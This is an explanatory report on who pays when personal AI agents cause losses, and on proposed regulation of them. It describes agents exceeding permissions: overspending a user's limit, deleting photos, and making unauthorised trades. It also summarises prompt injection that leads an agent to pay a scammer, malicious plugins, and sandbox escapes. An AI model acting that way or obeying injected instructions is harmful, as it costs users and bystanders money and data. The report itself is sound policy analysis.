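Users of Muse or Dots deal with a single company, which wrote the software, runs it and keeps the records. However, American terms for consumer software often cap a company's liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year. Under such a cap, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, about a quarter of the price of the chair, and someone on a free plan might get nothing.

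Most users won't have noticed such a clause. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and found new concerns about responsibility and liability. Birhane also cites earlier research showing that people don't really understand the terms they accept.

Some terms also make users responsible for what their agents do to others. After Meta bought Moltbook, the social network for agents, new terms made users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Such a clause can allocate losses between Moltbook and the user, but it doesn't bind an injured outsider who never accepted the terms. OpenClaw's licence likewise doesn't bind the bookkeeper's client. The client is free to sue, but that freedom is of little use without evidence of what went wrong.

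### Muse's terms and controls in the UK

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, after several weeks of talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law there. According to the CMA (2026), Meta changed its terms and conditions "to make them fairer for consumers". The CMA doesn't name the changed clauses, but it says that terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

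British consumers also have some rights that a company's terms can't remove. These come mainly from the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which covers purchases of goods, services and digital content, as Taylor Wessing's *CMA publishes guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains. A British user and an American user could therefore have different chances of getting their money back after the same accident with the same product.

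Published descriptions of Muse don't show much difference between its controls in the UK and the US, although the UK version might be expected to have stronger ones if liability produced controls. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), written for the American launch, says Muse checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) says UK users must approve each purchase, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method. The British rule is more explicit, but the American version may well work the same way for purchases. Axios reported at the American launch that users could restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

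This is only weak evidence against the argument for liability. Meta had designed Muse's controls before the talks in the UK, and the new terms are less than two weeks old. A company that runs one product in many countries also has a reason to design it for the country with the strictest rules, since maintaining several versions costs money. In that case, liability in one country would improve controls everywhere, so a comparison between countries would show no effect.

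Regulators could also influence the controls in other ways. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the UK's data protection regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The CMA and its fellow regulators have opened a form where users can report problems with any agent. The scheme and the form could both provide some of the missing data on accidents.

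The UK's financial regulator has warned companies that financial rules apply to them if their agents carry out regulated services, even if they call themselves technology providers, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). The regulator listed payment services among the regulated services, so the warning could matter for the $900 chair.

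### When an agent's purchase counts as unauthorised

US law protects people well against payments they didn't authorise, but when a user lets an agent pay for things, it may not be clear how much the user has authorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from Goodwin, a law firm with many clients in the payments business, separates the user's dispute with the bank from the one with the company behind the agent. Goodwin considers the dispute with the bank largely settled, mostly in the bank's favour.

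Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. The version on the government's eCFR website defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, defines access devices to include debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer.

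If the user had saved a debit card with the agent, the bank could treat the $900 payment as authorised because the user handed over the card details, even though the agent ignored the $200 limit. The bank could treat a payment the same way if a relative borrowed the card and overspent.

The regulation refers to a "person", and a computer program isn't a person in law, but this hardly helps the user. If the person is the company that runs the agent, the user loses because they gave that company the card. If a court decides instead that the user made the payment with the agent as a tool, the user also loses, because nobody else started it.

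Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives users a little more room to dispute a charge. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2012), a charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority is roughly the authority someone seems to have because of the cardholder's behaviour. In a ruling on FindLaw about a disputed company card, a US appeals court cited official guidance that state or other applicable law determines whether apparent authority exists, so whether an agent has it could vary by state. A user who had let the agent buy groceries for months and paid every bill would probably struggle to argue that it had no apparent authority to buy a chair.

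Cardholders can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some buyers to claim a delivery problem when they just dislike what the agent chose. If such a dispute succeeds, the merchant bears the loss in practice. The furniture shop may have delivered the chair the agent ordered, but it still pays for a mistake it had little chance of preventing, because it couldn't see the user's instructions or add an approval prompt. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's provider, but Goodwin thinks smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

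State law governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers, and it is harsher for the customer. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A one-person business whose agent sends money from the business account may therefore have less protection than a hobbyist.

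| How the money left | Is the payment unauthorised? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a debit card the user had given it | Probably not | The user |
| The agent used a credit card the user had given it | Probably not, but the user may be able to dispute the goods | The merchant if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the user |
| The agent sent a wire transfer or business payment | It binds the customer anyway if the bank followed the agreed procedure | The user |
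| A thief used a consumer card number stolen from the agent | Usually yes | The bank or the merchant |
| A client paid a false invoice | Usually not, because the client sent the money | The client, unless someone else is liable |

Prompt injection falls between these cases. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into paying a scammer, the bank could argue that the agent made the payment and was authorised to, because the user gave it the card. The user could argue that the payment was really made by the scammer, who was never given the card. Neither regulation's definition clearly settles this.

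### Disputes between the user and the agent's provider

A user who recovers nothing from the bank could seek compensation from the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers this the real area of risk, because no statute settles what happens when an agent exceeds its authority. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Even careful instructions leave something out. Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user specified but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the company could argue that the user never said so. The sale in Matt Robb's name raised a similar question. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Meta was investigating, and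 it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions.

Better records could settle some of these disputes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. But *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) criticises Google's tracking of agent payments because it doesn't get anyone's money back when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

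At the same conference, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Under that rule, the company that could have enforced the $200 limit would pay for the $900 chair. The rule would help less with the connecting flight, because the parties would still disagree about what the instructions were.

For now, users can best limit these losses before they happen. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs an identity verification company, recommends giving the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. With $200 in the account and no overdraft, the agent couldn't have bought the chair. But a user who pays by bank account has weaker grounds for a dispute than one who pays by credit card, so setting a firm limit this way may reduce the chance of a refund.

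### Blaming the AI in California

The bookkeeper's client can't rely on payment rules and probably has no contract with the agent's maker, so the client would need a general claim such as negligence. In most places, that means showing that someone owed the client a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the loss.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending such claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Muse deleted a Californian family's photos, Meta couldn't use the defence that Muse acted autonomously.

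AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The family would still have to prove its case, and Meta could dispute the cause, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame the family's own choices. The law also applies to people who use AI, so a freelancer whose agent deleted a client's files couldn't blame the agent either.

AB 316 makes little difference to the false invoice, because the thief rather than the AI caused the harm. The client's best claim is probably against the bookkeeper, since the two have a contract. A claim against OpenClaw's developers would be much harder, both because of the problem of proof and because many American courts don't allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss between parties who had no dealings with each other.

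### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than AB 316. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until then to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

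The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data unless the data is used for professional purposes, so it includes family photos but not a freelancer's client files. If the family can restore the photos from a backup for free, there may be no loss to compensate. The directive also drops the previous directive's 500-euro threshold for property damage. A company can't use its terms to exclude or limit this liability, so a clause capping damages at a year's fees wouldn't hold.

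Several parts of the directive make it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is likely to be true. These rules suit agents quite well, because the provider usually holds the logs.

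The family would still have to persuade a court that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. If the user said "delete the old photos" and the agent deleted every photo from before 2020, it may have done what it was told. The family would have a stronger case if the agent deleted photos when asked to clear temporary files, or if the company had advertised an approval step that never appeared.

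The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw's foundation is a non-profit and gives the software away, so it is probably exempt, though lawyers might argue that corporate sponsorship makes its activity commercial. The exemption doesn't extend to a company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product, and that company can be liable for a defect in OpenClaw's part of it. Muse's free tier is not exempt merely because users don't pay, since Meta supplies it as part of its business.

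The directive does little about the other two losses. It provides no compensation for purely financial losses, so it doesn't cover the chair or the false invoice. It also treats leaks separately from destruction of data, so a victim of a leak would normally have to rely on data protection law.

### Whether liability would produce controls

The argument that liability makes agents safer rests on four premises: the maker can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else, the victim can prove the cause, the loss is large enough to be worth claiming, and the victim can bring a claim against a maker who is able to pay. If any of these is false, the maker may bear little of the loss.

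| Loss and agent | Who probably pays today | Premise most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, self-hosted | The family | No maker the family can reach |
| Photos, vendor-hosted | The family, or the vendor under the new EU rules | The sum may not be worth claiming |
| Chair, self-hosted | The user or the merchant | No maker the user can reach |
| Chair, vendor-hosted | The user, the merchant or a vendor that offers a refund | Proof that the agent exceeded its instructions |
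| False invoice, self-hosted | The client or the bookkeeper | Proof that the agent leaked the credential |
| False invoice, vendor-hosted | The client or the bookkeeper | Proof that this leak led to this fraud |

The premise about prevention holds best for vendor-hosted agents. Meta can add a confirmation step for every user at once, and it already offers a return guarantee on eligible purchases. With a self-hosted agent, the developers can supply better defaults, but only the user knows which folder holds the photos and whether they are backed up. Making the developers pay for all losses would give users less reason to take easy precautions.

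The false invoice is the hardest case to prove, because the client and the bookkeeper may never learn where the thief got the credential. A vendor would probably discover a large breach of its own systems, and many laws would require it to tell the people affected. But the same password might also have leaked somewhere else, so it could still be hard to show that the vendor's breach led to the invoice.

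The main obstacle to suing over the photos is the small size of the claim. They may be irreplaceable to the family, but their market value is close to zero, and legal systems differ in whether they award money for distress. If the family has a 50% chance of winning $500 and suing costs $300 in time and fees, they lose $50 on average by suing. Across ten thousand such families, the damage would total $5 million. Group lawsuits exist for this situation, but American consumer terms often require customers to bring claims individually.

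A maker that expects few claims has less reason to invest in safety. In the earlier hypothetical, a control prevented average losses of $60 a year to the user and $90 to other people. A maker that had to pay for all of this harm would spend up to $150 a year per user on the control. Suppose instead that other people can't recover anything, one user in four makes a claim, and half of those claims succeed. The control then saves the maker only $60 × 1/4 × 1/2 = $7.50 a year. The maker would refuse to spend $100 on it, although doing so would leave society $50 better off.

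Self-hosted agents have a more basic problem, which is that a developer like OpenClaw's small foundation probably couldn't pay much in damages. If courts could make volunteers pay for the harm their code does, many would probably stop publishing it, and users would lose the software without gaining any controls. This is a good reason for the EU's exemption, but it also means liability gives the least protection to the users whose agents have the weakest defaults.

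The best evidence for the argument is the advice lawyers give. In one alert, Goodwin recommends that companies behind agents set limits on amounts and merchants, pause for confirmation when a purchase is unusual, keep retrievable records and let users withdraw permission easily. Goodwin recommends these safety controls as a legal defence. The same alert reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instructions and enforce the limits the user has set. Following these rules protects a company from Visa's fines but not from its customers' claims.

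A control that protects the company in court may not protect the user. Each time a user clicks "approve", the company gains evidence that the user authorised the action, even if the user didn't read the prompt. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore add more prompts, and the user would pay less attention to each. A spending limit or a delay before deletion reduces harm even if the user is careless, but it produces less evidence that the user was at fault. Courts could correct for this by asking whether a prompt was likely to work, not only whether the user clicked it.

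Some companies add controls without a court order. Railway extended its delay on deletions within days of PocketOS's public complaint, when its customers were watching and could leave. Concern for reputation can prompt changes faster than a lawsuit, but only when an accident becomes public and people know which company was responsible. A stranger who paid a false invoice usually can't tell which company that was.

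### Insurance and purchase protection

If the maker doesn't pay, the user could in principle insure against the loss. An insurer that charged less for safer agents would give users a reason to turn on safety controls. It could also check settings that users don't understand.

Home insurance mainly covers physical damage and injuries to other people, so it often doesn't cover deleted files or unwanted purchases. Cyber insurance for individuals, where it exists, tends to cover hacking and fraud, and an agent that deletes photos while carrying out its owner's request hasn't been hacked. Such a policy might help the bookkeeper, but personal policies commonly exclude business losses. It's unclear whether any insurer sells individuals a policy that explicitly covers an agent's own mistakes.

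The risk is also difficult to price. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 users, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $2,000. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 1,000 claims a year, usually give or take 60, at a total cost of about $2 million. A premium of $20 per user would cover the average claims but not administration. But many users run the same software and the same few models. If the 1% is instead the chance that one faulty update harms all of them at once, the average cost is still $2 million a year, but the insurer owes $200 million in the year it happens. It would have to charge more, limit the cover or find another company to share the risk. It also has no published accident rate from which to estimate the real chance of a loss.

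Some researchers want to put a price on this risk. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the request and loses the money on a leveraged bet. The paper argues that nobody currently has to repay the user, and calls this the defining vulnerability of agents. This is probably too sweeping, because a user might have a contract claim or be able to dispute a card charge, but it describes the self-hosted case fairly well.

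American Express has come closest to offering individuals cover for an agent's errors. It announced the scheme on 14 April, when few people were using agents to shop (Fortune, 2026). Kiplinger wrote in November that American Express was the only card provider offering such protection. But American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says the company will provide the protection "in the future", so it may not apply to cardholders yet.

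The published terms are narrow:

- The card must be a US credit card from American Express, and the agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express a record of what the cardholder asked for, which the cardholder has confirmed.
- The purchase must differ from that record, and the cardholder has to start a return first where possible.
- American Express may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" chair.

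If the claim succeeds, American Express covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused directly. The user who asked for a chair under $200 would have a strong claim, because anyone can check the price against the limit. The traveller with the impossible connection might not, unless the recorded request mentioned the time needed between flights.

These conditions show how a company that agrees to pay for mistakes can also bring about controls. To qualify, an agent has to identify itself, get the user's confirmation and leave a record that someone else can check. American Express also plans to let cardholders set spending limits in its app. It has a commercial reason to do this, because it earns money when people use its cards and loses money when it has to give refunds.

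A self-hosted agent could qualify for American Express's coverage only if someone registered it and connected it to the developer kit. OpenClaw's maintainers might do this for all users, but a user can change the software afterwards, and American Express would then have to decide whether the modified version was still the agent it had agreed to cover. A hobbyist who has changed many of the settings and runs many skills written by strangers is a poor risk for any insurer.

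## Whether the law should require basic controls

An insurer can turn away a hobbyist who has changed many of an agent's settings, and a lawsuit can only follow the harm. A mandate works earlier. It is a law that obliges whoever supplies a product to build in a control, whether or not customers ask for it. The case for applying one to personal agents has four premises:

- Some of the losses fall on people who never chose to use an agent.
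- Users can't judge the risk well enough to protect themselves.
- A few controls are cheap enough to require of every supplier.
- A rule can reach the people who supply the software.

Lawmakers would have a reason to require basic controls if agents harmed people other than their users, or if users showed poor judgement. Whether a requirement is practical depends on what the controls cost and who supplies the software.

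### How well the premises hold

Some losses fall on third parties who had no say in whether an agent ran, such as the rental firms that lost a weekend's bookings through PocketOS's agent. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, warned in March of a worse harm, that malicious OpenClaw plugins can turn a device into a "botnet node", according to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026). An opponent can fairly reply that a rule affecting millions of users needs more support than a handful of documented victims. These harms are hard to trace, which is as much a reason to collect better evidence as to require controls now.

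The evidence that users can't judge the risk is stronger, since even specialist tools give conflicting results. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 skill submissions to ClawHub using three scanners. More than 80% of the skills flagged as malicious were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% by all three. But the same figures also weaken the case for a mandate, because officials deciding which skills are safe would have to rely on similar scanners. Users also know things that officials don't, such as whether a laptop holds anything worth stealing.

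A unique password is the usual example of a simple control for household devices. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) describes California's ban on shared default passwords as fairly easy to implement, needing little maintenance, and adequate against the attack it targets. Few controls on agents are both this easy and this effective. OpenClaw already has a sandbox, so requiring it would be less work for the developers than building one, but some of users' tasks would stop working. The sandbox might also protect users less than they expect. Zheng and colleagues report a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default defences succeeded only 17% of the time on average. Escaping from the sandbox was one of the most reliable attacks.

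A rule can't reach every supplier either. Anyone can copy OpenClaw's code, switch the protections off again and publish the result from another country. This matters less if most beginners install the official version and leave its settings alone, as they probably do. A harder problem is that the supplier may be an unpaid volunteer.

### Two users and the objection from freedom

Some people object to a mandate even if all four premises are true, because they think adults should be free to take risks with their own property. Suppose Ana runs OpenClaw on a spare laptop that holds only her own files, and Ben connects it to his family's shared account, which contains his wife's calendar, their children's photos and a saved payment card.

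If the agent wipes Ana's laptop, she bears the loss, and she may have set the laptop aside because she expected something like this. A sandbox that she couldn't remove would protect her from a risk she had accepted and might spoil the experiment. But someone who hijacks the laptop can use it to attack strangers, so other people have some interest in whether she installs security updates and keeps the control page off the internet.

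Ben can't accept a risk on his wife's behalf, so the argument from freedom is much weaker here. But he can already legally delete the photos by hand or lend the password to a careless relative, and few people want officials to regulate that. An agent differs mainly in how fast it acts and how easily it can do something Ben never intended, which supports a precaution but hardly a ban.

OpenClaw cannot reliably determine whose photos are in an account, so a rule that treated Ana and Ben differently would be hard to write. A rule could instead depend on what they connect. If every newly connected account started as read-only, Ana would rarely notice, because she connects almost nothing. Ben would have to take a deliberate step before the agent could delete a photo. He could still do so without asking his wife, so the default would protect her only partly. Requiring consent from everyone who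 shares an account would protect her better, but a company would have to identify them all.

Ana's objection is therefore strong against a control she can't remove and weak against a default she can change in a minute.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

From December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require safe defaults in many software products. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software together with any remote processing by the maker that the product needs to work. Makers will have to supply these products "with a secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities (Annex I, Springlex, 2024). A product is secure by default if its protective settings are already on and the user has to act to turn them off.

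OpenClaw's current settings, with the sandbox and the approval prompts off, would be hard to defend under this requirement. Its foundation probably won't have to defend them, because the act treats free software differently depending on who supplies it and how they earn money. The European Commission explained the distinctions in guidance adopted on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities to look to it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it sorts people and organisations roughly as follows:

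- An individual who gives software away is outside the act. A donation link doesn't change this, unless donating is in effect the price of access.
- Contributors who send in code but don't control its release have no duties.
- An organisation that publishes free software and doesn't make money from it may be an open-source steward, with light duties.
- Anyone who charges for the software itself is a manufacturer. Manufacturers have the full set of duties, which generally include handling vulnerabilities for at least five years.
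- Free software can also count as commercial if the supplier uses it to make money from other products, or requires personal data for purposes other than security and compatibility.

The foundation looks like a steward because it is a non-profit that sustains software which companies build into their own products. Under the act, financial support from such companies doesn't in itself make a project commercial. A steward's main duty, according to Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), is to document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. The act also extends part of the reporting duty to stewards who help develop the software, but exempts them from fines. It doesn't require stewards to supply a secure default.

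Microsoft would count as a manufacturer under the act if it sold an agent built on OpenClaw in the EU. It would have to check the OpenClaw code inside its product, tell the maintainers about any flaw it found and, where appropriate, give them the fix. Hobbyists would then get the fix in an update, but they wouldn't get Microsoft's settings. The act may therefore improve OpenClaw's code for everyone without changing its default settings.

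The law could also burden a free safety tool more than the agent it protects. Nvidia gives away NemoClaw, a sandbox for OpenClaw, but earns money from the chips that run it. A lawyer could argue that this makes NemoClaw a commercial product with the full duties of a manufacturer, while OpenClaw has only the lighter duties of a steward.

For vendor-hosted agents, whether the act applies depends largely on whether people install anything. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the act covers an app downloaded to a phone, but not a web application used only through a browser, unless it supports a product the act covers. If Meta offered Muse in the EU as a phone app, the act would cover the app and very likely the cloud machine it depends on. A rival that worked only in a browser could fall outside the act, though a separate EU directive covers medium-sized or larger cloud companies.

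The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report attacks and severe incidents started on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Recent changes to EU law have not changed these dates. One of those changes, in effect since 2 August 2026, aligns the cybersecurity requirement in the EU's AI Act with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. Linklaters describes a separate proposal to let companies report incidents under several EU laws through a single entry point.

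Manufacturers still lack the harmonised standards that will explain specifically how to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. In July the Commission proposed moving this year's drafting deadlines back by two months (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, 2026). Until the standards exist, nobody can be sure what a secure default means for an agent. The act also may not cover an agent that misunderstands its owner and deletes an inbox, because the act's definitions centre on vulnerabilities and security incidents.

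### What the UK's device law changed

The UK has required basic security in household devices since 29 April 2024, long enough to look for effects. It started with a voluntary code in 2018, which was meant to move the burden of security away from consumers. A later government report argued against leaving the matter to industry because companies had too little incentive to follow good practice, as *Ask the Experts* (2020) recounts. Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Regulations* sets out the three resulting requirements:

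- no universal or easily guessable default passwords
- public information on how to report a security problem
- public information on the minimum period for security updates

The best evidence on the second of these comes from Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*. Every year they check whether makers of popular devices have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells researchers how to report a flaw. They also sample the makers whose products large retailers sell. The table gives the share of makers with a policy.

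| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% | +13 points |
| EU | 61% | 77% | +16 points |
| US | 45% | 78% | +32 points |

British shops had the highest share of makers with a policy in both years, and at three of them every maker in the 2025 sample had one. But the share rose fastest in the US, which the British law doesn't cover. The law may still have raised the American figure, because a company that publishes a policy for British buyers publishes it for everyone. The samples also changed between the two years, which makes the increases harder to compare. At Walmart, for example, the researchers checked 29 makers in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

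The worldwide trend doesn't settle the question either. The share of makers with a policy rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022, or about 4.4 points a year. It then rose to 40.5% in 2025, or about 4.5 points a year, and the law took effect during that period. Some of the new policies refer to the British law by name, which is more direct evidence of its influence. The law probably led some makers to adopt a policy, but nobody can say how many.

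A disclosure policy also only gives people a way to report a flaw. Tefal's product manuals give the web address of a disclosure policy, but the page no longer loads. On passwords, *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a study of the manuals for 170 devices, which found that 4.7% of the manuals described a default password. That suggests the old practice of shipping devices with default passwords is now rare, but without an earlier figure it doesn't show that the law is the reason.

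Firms seem to get better protection here too. Panesar and colleagues found that 44 of 48 makers of connected devices for businesses (92%) had a policy, more than twice the share among makers of consumer devices.

The regulator has been lenient so far. Vigilance Security Magazine gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but IoT Insider reports that in the first year the regulator preferred to help companies comply. Its published enforcement lists have no separate heading for connected devices, so readers can't quickly count how often it has used its powers.

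Australia has adopted the same three rules. Pascoe, Cheung and Tjeuw (2026), in *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices*, found that suppliers' awareness was mixed at first. A government considering similar rules for agents could avoid some of the uncertainty by measuring default settings before the rules take effect. The British government commissioned a study of manufacturers, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, before its own law applied, so repeating that study could be informative.

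### Official warnings about agents in 2026

Most of what officials have said about personal agents this year is advice. CNCERT issued an alert on 10 March that described OpenClaw's default security settings as "extremely fragile", according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). CNCERT added that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click installation of OpenClaw. Three days later, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were open to the internet (Zhao, 2026).

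China Daily describes guidelines that go further than most Western advice. They tell individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, to avoid running it with administrator rights and to keep sensitive personal data away from it. This is sound advice, but an agent set up entirely this way couldn't manage its user's email. The guidelines also call on cloud companies to assess security and strengthen the baseline protection of their servers.

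That part might have more effect if it became binding. A company that offers one-click installation chooses the settings for every customer who uses it. Three Chinese companies ran the servers that hosted about half of the exposed instances in the March count, and changing their templates would be far easier than persuading tens of thousands of users.

| Source | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
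| Dutch data protection authority, 12 February | Users, whom it warns not to use tools such as OpenClaw | Advice |
| CNCERT, 10 March | Users of OpenClaw | Advice |
| Chinese guidelines, March | Individuals and cloud companies | Advice |
| Joint guidance from six authorities, including the US agencies CISA and NSA | Those adopting agents | Advice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September | Manufacturers of products within its scope | Binding |
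| EU Cyber Resilience Act, safe defaults from December 2027 | Manufacturers | Binding from that date |
| UK device law, since April 2024 | Suppliers of connected devices | Binding, but written for devices |

Regulators disagree on how urgent the matter is. After the Dutch warning, the head of the UK's data protection authority treated agents as a concern for the future, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. By November, however, the same authority had agreed a monitoring scheme with Meta for Muse.

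The warnings require nothing of suppliers and depend on users to act. An official alert can help a careful reader, but not someone who installs an agent without checking for alerts.

### Unpaid developers and premature standards

A rule written with Meta in mind could be impossible for a volunteer to follow. Suppose someone publishes an agent as a weekend project, it has 200 users, and adding a sandbox would take 40 hours. At $20 an hour, the work would cost $800, or $4 per user. That is well worth it if the control is worth $150 a year per user to society, as in the earlier example, but the volunteer would do all the work and get almost none of the benefit. The easiest way to comply would be to take the project down, and its users might then move to a worse one.

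This is a good reason to exempt unpaid individuals, but the exemption leaves their users with the least protection. The exemption also depends on who publishes the software, regardless of how many people use it. OpenClaw already had hundreds of thousands of GitHub stars in the spring of 2026, when it was still Peter Steinberger's free personal project. If the Cyber Resilience Act had fully applied then, it probably wouldn't have covered him. Lawmakers could set a threshold based on the number of users, but the developer of a free program often doesn't know that number, and stars are a poor estimate of it.

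The foundation has a weaker claim to an exemption. It has paid staff and corporate sponsors, and making its existing sandbox work on a new installation is easier than building one. It might still lose volunteers if compliance took up the time they wanted to spend on features.

Lawmakers could also act too early and require the wrong control. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, a law drafted a year ago might well have required agents to ask for approval before every command, and suppliers would now have to keep showing prompts that many users approve without reading.

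A weak standard can persist because suppliers have little reason to exceed it. *IDIoT* (2017) points out that makers subject to minimum standards often meet only the minimum, since extra security costs money and rarely wins customers. If the law required a scan of every skill, a repository could comply with one scanner, although the comparison on ClawHub suggests that another scanner would often give a different result.

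Waiting is also risky. The UK's law took effect six years after its voluntary code. A government that took as long to regulate agents would not have binding rules until 2032, and by then people may rely on agents for much more of their lives.

Lawmakers can reduce both risks by requiring a result and leaving the method open. For example, a rule could require that a newly installed agent be unable to delete files outside its own folder until the user allows it. Anyone could test this on a spare computer, and a developer could replace the sandbox with something better without breaking the law. The EU's phrase "secure by default" is more flexible, but suppliers have to wait for a standard to explain it. A fixed review date would also help, because a control that works well this year may not suit the agents people use in three years.

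### Three rules applied to three projects

Three possible rules would affect OpenClaw, Muse and the 200-user hobby project very differently. A safe-defaults rule would require a new agent to start in a sandbox, with read-only access to each account. A label rule would require suppliers to display the result of an independent security test. A reporting rule would require them to tell an authority about serious incidents.

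| Rule | OpenClaw | Muse | Hobby project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Reaches the foundation only if the law asks more than the EU asks of stewards. Costs engineering time and broken tasks | Reaches Meta. Costs little for isolation, more for narrower permissions | Reaches one volunteer, who may withdraw the project |
| Security label | Reaches the foundation. Someone has to pay for a test of each major version | Reaches Meta, which can easily pay | Reaches one volunteer. The test may cost more than the project's income |
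| Incident reporting | Reaches the foundation, which can't see what happens on users' machines | Reaches Meta, which has the records | Reaches one volunteer, who may hear of nothing |

Requiring safe defaults would affect OpenClaw's users the most. The maintainers would have to make the sandbox work without configuration and then answer complaints about whatever it broke. Some users would choose to turn it off, but beginners would no longer have to find the setting to turn it on. Meta already isolates Muse, so the rule would affect that agent mainly through the details of its permissions. Matt Robb's sale showed how much a single permission can cover.

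A label would suit Muse better than OpenClaw because most Muse users have much the same product, although Meta can change the service at any time, so a tester would need continuing access. OpenClaw has thousands of options, and a label could describe only the default configuration. The EU's CE mark, which indicates that a product meets the legal requirements, isn't available to stewards, but the Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for free software. Users, public bodies or companies that rely on the code could pay for these attestations, which would spare the foundation the cost, and smaller projects could be covered too.

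IASME's *One Year On* puts the cost of certification and security controls for a household device at "often just a few hundred pounds". IASME is a certification body, so it has an interest in making the cost sound low. An agent that changes every month would also need testing more often than a household device. Even a few hundred pounds would take up much of a $1,000 grant like pgbot's. If the label were voluntary, a hobby project would probably go without one, and users might wrongly assume it was about as safe as products that had one.

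Incident reporting would do the least to protect the person who has the accident, but it could supply the accident rate that users, insurers and lawmakers lack. The EU's reporting duty is a possible model. A manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

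A reporting rule for agents would have to cover accidents as well as attacks, with a threshold high enough to exclude trivial mistakes. Suppose 3 million people use Muse each week and one in 100,000 has a serious accident. Meta would file 30 reports a week, or 1,560 a year. At $1,000 each, the reports would cost about $1.6 million a year, or roughly 50 cents per weekly user. Meta could afford that, and the reports would be more informative than the few accidents that reach the press, provided the authority published the totals promptly. The EU's cybersecurity agency only has to report on trends every 24 months.

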